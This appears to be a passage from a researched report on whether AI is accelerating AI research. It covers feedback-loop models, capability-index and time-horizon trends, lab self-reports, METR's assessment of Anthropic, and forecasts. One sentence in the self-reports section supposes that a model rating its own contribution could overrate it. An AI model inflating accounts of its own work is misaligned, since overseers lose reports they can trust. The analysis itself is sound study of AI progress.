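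The growth spurts described earlier come from help with only one part of an algorithm. In the example of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, the benefit of improving one of them shrinks as follows:

| Efficiency of the assisted process | Total compute | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 percent |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33 percent |
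| 4 | 62.5 | 1.60 | 0.20 percent |
| 10 | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09 percent |

The last column is one of the elasticities in the feedback loop, so as it falls, the loop weakens in proportion. If AI's help added 1.0 to the total elasticity at the start, it adds only 0.4 once the assisted process is four times as efficient. A spurt can also end because a process nears its natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

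### A reproduction number for AI progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts gains, rising difficulty and delay into one model. Its central quantity works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects:

reproduction number = surviving recursive gain / hardness

The *recursive gain* is how much a small advance in AI capability could raise later research productivity. Only the part that reaches the next system counts, and some is lost, for instance when an AI's ideas fail evaluation. *Hardness* is how much the same advance lowers research productivity by using up easier ideas. If the number combining these effects is above 1, a small extra advance leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

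In the basic model, more staff and chips speed up progress without changing this number. A well-funded field can therefore advance quickly even when the number is below 1, and a field may look no different just after the number passes 1.

Burtsev measures capability on a scale *x*, from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and sets hardness at 2/(1 − *x*). If the gain is 3 and all of it survives, the reproduction number is 3(1 − *x*)/2.

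| Capability *x* | Hardness | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 |

Amplification ends a third of the way to the limit, though progress continues and the lead already gained remains. In Burtsev's own scenario with a gain of 3, only half of the gain remains at first, and this share rises with capability. In that case, the number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06, and exceeds 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the scale. A new method that raised the limit could start another period of amplification.

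### Why delay matters

An improvement can't help with research until it is part of a working system. In Burtsev's model, this delay caps the rate at which an extra advance can grow, even with unlimited research capacity:

highest amplification rate = ln(reproduction number) / delay

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the cap is 0.405/0.5, or about 0.81 a year. An extra advance then grows at most 2.25-fold in a year, because each of the two cycles multiplies it by 1.5. Halving the cycle to three months would double the cap.

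Adding research capacity brings the amplification rate closer to the cap, but each addition raises it by less. In Burtsev's equation, the rate is 0.29 if capability growth multiplied by hardness is 1 a year. The rate rises to 0.43 if that product is 2 a year, and to 0.68 if it is 10. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related limit. Extra AI researchers save less time when one piece of research has to wait for another.

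The half-year cycle is only an assumption that Burtsev considers plausible. Cycle length may also vary by type of improvement, since a laboratory can start using a new tool in days but may need months to train a new model.

### What laboratories gain from each other

Laboratories also pass on improvements through published research, shared software and people who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so an advance in either one would fade if it stayed there, but each also passes on 0.4 of its advance to the other. If both begin with an advance of 1, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next cycle, so the advances grow.

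The same happens when the advance starts in only one laboratory:

| Cycle | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

Laboratory A's own records would at first show the effect fading, even though the total grows by 10 percent per cycle. Someone measuring only inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

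Sharing between laboratories raises their shared reproduction number only if each learns from the other. If B learns from A but A learns nothing from B, the number stays at 0.7. With transfers of 0.4 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, it is 0.9. Distillation by followers therefore doesn't create a self-sustaining loop unless the leaders also learn something useful from them.

Burtsev compares an open group of laboratories with a closed one in a simulation. The open group puts in 20 percent less research effort but gets from one chosen capability threshold to a higher one in 2.8 years, while the closed group takes 6.1 years. This shows that sharing can matter more than effort, but not that it does in real laboratories, because Burtsev chose the simulation's values for illustration and there are no direct estimates of recursive gain or hardness.

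### When revenue buys the missing inputs

Most of these models hold compute fixed, so they leave out the loop in which revenue pays for more chips and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this loop with technological loops, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

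Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for adding the loops together, and an invented example shows how small contributions can matter. In the earlier case, the direct effect is 0.2 and the AI loop has a strength of 0.6, which becomes 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75 in this version of the condition, short of the required 1. Suppose that 1 percent more capability raises revenue by 0.1 percent, and 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 2 percent. The formula assumes that investment rises in proportion to revenue, so extra training compute contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If chips for experiments and AI researchers add another 0.1, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates.

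Money can relieve some limits better than others:

| Limit | Evidence so far | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experiments | Conflicting estimates from four companies | Buy research compute |
| Algorithms that need scale | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | Pay for larger training runs |
| Agents run out of easy improvements | One small contest and informal reports | Pay for stronger models |
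| Gains only in easily checked tasks | Plausible assumption | Pay people to build tests for other work |
| Long development cycles | Assumed length | Shorten some steps, but not those that must wait for others |
| Little exchange between laboratories | Assumed values | Hire people who know other methods |

Chips also need buildings and electricity, which take time to provide even when a company has the money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger research budgets.

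How soon hardware becomes a limit depends heavily on how fast it grows. In one of Burtsev's examples, moving from one capability threshold to the next takes 100 times as much compute, and available compute grows by about 28 percent a year. Without spare capacity at the start, the move would take about 18 years. If compute instead grew 3.3-fold a year, the estimated rate for the world's stock of AI chips, it would take about four years.

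## What the record of AI progress shows

Published measurements can be used to partly test the growth models. Yearly gains on the capability index would keep growing under self-sustaining acceleration, and would shrink if worse data or harder research were slowing progress. From the autumn of 2024 to the summer of 2026, the index rose at a steady rate that was faster than before.

### The capability index

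The change came with *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the record by date instead of model type and found that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024.

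The table compares some record scores with the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026. The last column gives the range in which nine out of ten new records should fall if that trend continues.

| Model | Date | Score | Trend line | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 147.4 to 153.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | 151.4 to 157.9 |
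| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | 155.4 to 162.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 11 November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 | 164.4 to 174.0 |

The first four models lie within about a point of the line, as expected after a one-off speed-up. The last, Claude Fable 5.2, is the best sign so far that the pace has risen again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored higher than the trend before Astra predicted. It is 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. But it is one model at the very edge of the range, and one record in 20 should land above the range by chance. Scores also shift a little between editions of the index.

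In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the shape of the trend more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, to the early part of three records: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. They then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Across the three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some curves whose growth keeps accelerating also did well on individual measures, so the test doesn't rule out a continuing acceleration.

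A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace could easily go undetected.

Developers make reasoning models in large part through reinforcement learning on the models' own checked attempts, and progress sped up on tests of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This fits the idea that learning from a system's own outputs sped up progress. But Epoch AI notes that developers also began to use more computing power on each answer in the same few months, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated using the trend lines.

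### Time horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows a similar speed-up, but its size depends on where the measurement starts:

| Period | Doubling time of the 50 percent horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the same update as showing that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the horizon at an 80 percent success rate was doubling every 4.2 months, and Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year. These figures all indicate that progress became faster, but they differ on how much faster.

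In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. The correction affects the newest models most, so the recent growth rate is also somewhat lower than the January figures suggest.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are now too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above that unreliable with its present tasks. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to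 50 percent. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up again after the spring of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A company can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it uses only a small part of the company's compute. Raising its share from 1 to 10 percent is a tenfold increase, but once the share reaches 50 percent, it can at most double. Further growth then has to come from more chips or better methods. The index had shown no such slowdown by November 2026.

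### Why a faster trend does not identify its cause

Companies hired more people, bought more chips and paid for more data while their AI systems were becoming better at research. Any of these could have raised the pace. Cunningham and colleagues show how to combine them. In their model, growth in research effort is the average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending:

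growth of effort = staff share × staff growth + experiment share × experiment growth + AI share × growth in AI use

This example measures growth as the logarithm of the yearly factor. It assumes that each year staff grows 2.5-fold, compute for experiments 3.3-fold, and compute for running AI researchers tenfold. The first two rates are close to published estimates, but the third rate and the spending shares below are invented.

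| Staff share | Experiment share | AI share | Yearly growth of effort | Part of that growth from AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 5 percent | 3.2-fold | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 40 percent | 30 percent | 4.2-fold | 48 percent |

AI use accounts for a tenth of the growth or almost half, depending on one unpublished share. Even the larger figure would not measure feedback, because a company can run ten times as many AI researchers by buying more chips. A test of feedback would have to keep staff, chips, data spending and the research goal fixed, and change only the AI system that the researchers use.

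Revenue has not grown at a steady rate either. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. This would have happened even if neither company's growth had sped up. Progress at the frontier could accelerate for the same reason if a faster company takes the lead from a slower one.

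### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how much research their AI systems do. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80 percent in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent in February 2026 | 26 percent in August 2026 |
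| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent in March 2026 | 46 percent in October 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent in March 2026 | 35 percent in October 2026 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which also reported the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing for himself, tried to work out what that rise implies for research. If an engineer spends half her time on code and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportions, she could finish only twice as many projects, and so produce only twice as much code, even if code took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means the proportions are not fixed. The extra code may replace some of the other work, or much of it may produce nothing useful. A commenter on Kwa's post favours the less impressive explanation,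 that programmers now try more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

The second row comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. The rise is too large for small rating errors to explain, but a model that overrates its own part would inflate both the level and the trend.

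The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* are closer to a test of ability because they count successes. But the average combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a training run, 35 percent of attempts to launch one, and 25 percent of attempts to write code for running models.

In a rare disclosure of spending, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, up 62 percent from September. That is $600,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower, but the figure suggests that running AI systems is no longer a negligible part of research spending. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months.

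### An outside look at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI systems have sped up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, compute figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

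Part of this speed-up appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi notes that, with public models alone, one can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview brought a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The size of the estimate also depends on the date the analyst chooses for splitting the record. When Anthropic ran this kind of comparison for Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

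METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks most of the present acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI, although other causes played a large part in late 2025. The public can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the gain. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

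Anthropic's published estimates were lower. In August 2026, it said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to thezvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI and gave an estimate of at least 1.5-fold.

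These figures conflict less than they seem to, because METR's factor of 2 covers all causes. If AI accounts for 60 percent of the extra speed, its contribution is a factor of 1.6, which also fits the system card. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

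Employees believe they have gained far more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If people's work has a weight of one third in research effort, as its share of the cost suggests, a 12-fold gain multiplies total effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. That is close to METR's estimate, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the answers came from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

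A doubled pace is not the same as self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic was still adding people and chips, so its record doesn't show what would have happened without them. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it revised its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data. Still, METR's findings make it more likely that the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which fell below their 15 percent threshold, missed a recent rise in AI's contribution.

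### Independent tests of AI research

Outsiders who gave AI systems complete research tasks have been less impressed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have since appeared, but these cases show that an agent can carry out experiments without producing research that an expert accepts.

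Epoch AI ran a similar test, giving six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) conclude in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" do these jobs.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if AI systems were rapidly getting better at research. OpenAI's November figures weaken his case, since success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours doubled in seven months. But the two sets of tasks may differ, and OpenAI estimated the later success rates itself.

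These tests and METR's assessment are compatible. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. An AI assistant can save a researcher weeks of engineering even if it cannot choose a good question or judge the answer.

### Has inherited material slowed progress?

If model collapse or a shortage of human text were slowing AI progress, we would expect new models to gain fewer index points per year, pretraining loss to stop improving, and each generation of models to lose variety and rare facts.

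The index shows no slowdown. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time. These figures could eventually reveal a shortage of good text, but only after accounting for increases in model size and compute, which also lower perplexity. The University of Copenhagen's finding that newer models give somewhat more diverse answers also counts against a steady collapse in variety. No comparable record exists for rare facts.

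This evidence rules out the claim that machine-made text has already stopped the frontier from advancing, but each new batch of text may now help less. Epoch AI's separate trend for models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because Epoch AI classifies every later model as a reasoning model. Since then, no public series has tracked what pretraining alone contributes, so gains from reinforcement learning could have hidden a decline in gains from text. Villalobos and colleagues also forecast a median year of 2028 for using up the stock, so a steady index in 2026 hardly contradicts their forecast.

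Rising difficulty may be hidden in a similar way. Bogaart and colleagues report that the index rose in a nearly straight line while the yearly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year. The record shows that the factors speeding progress have together been stronger than those slowing it, but it doesn't measure either separately.

### Forecasts and the assumption that divides them

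The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and each generation helps build a better one sooner. The group relies heavily on METR's time horizon, which it has called the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the time horizon's recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

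A simple calculation shows how much depends on feedback. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to 2,048 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes four months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| 10 percent less time than the one before | 21 months |
| The same time | 28 months |
| 10 percent more time than the one before | 38 months |

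The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

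Even the slowest course in the table ends within a few years, so a modest difference in doubling times can't explain a gap of two decades. The larger disagreement is about how strong the feedback remains and which kinds of work it improves. Forecasts of rapid compounding depend on better performance on checkable research tasks making further research faster, and on the resulting systems also mastering work that is hard to check. The institute's dates make more sense if the feedback weakens or stays mostly within programming and mathematics. METR's assessment supports the compounding view for well-specified tasks at one company, but nobody has yet measured such a feedback loop for the rest of the economy's work.
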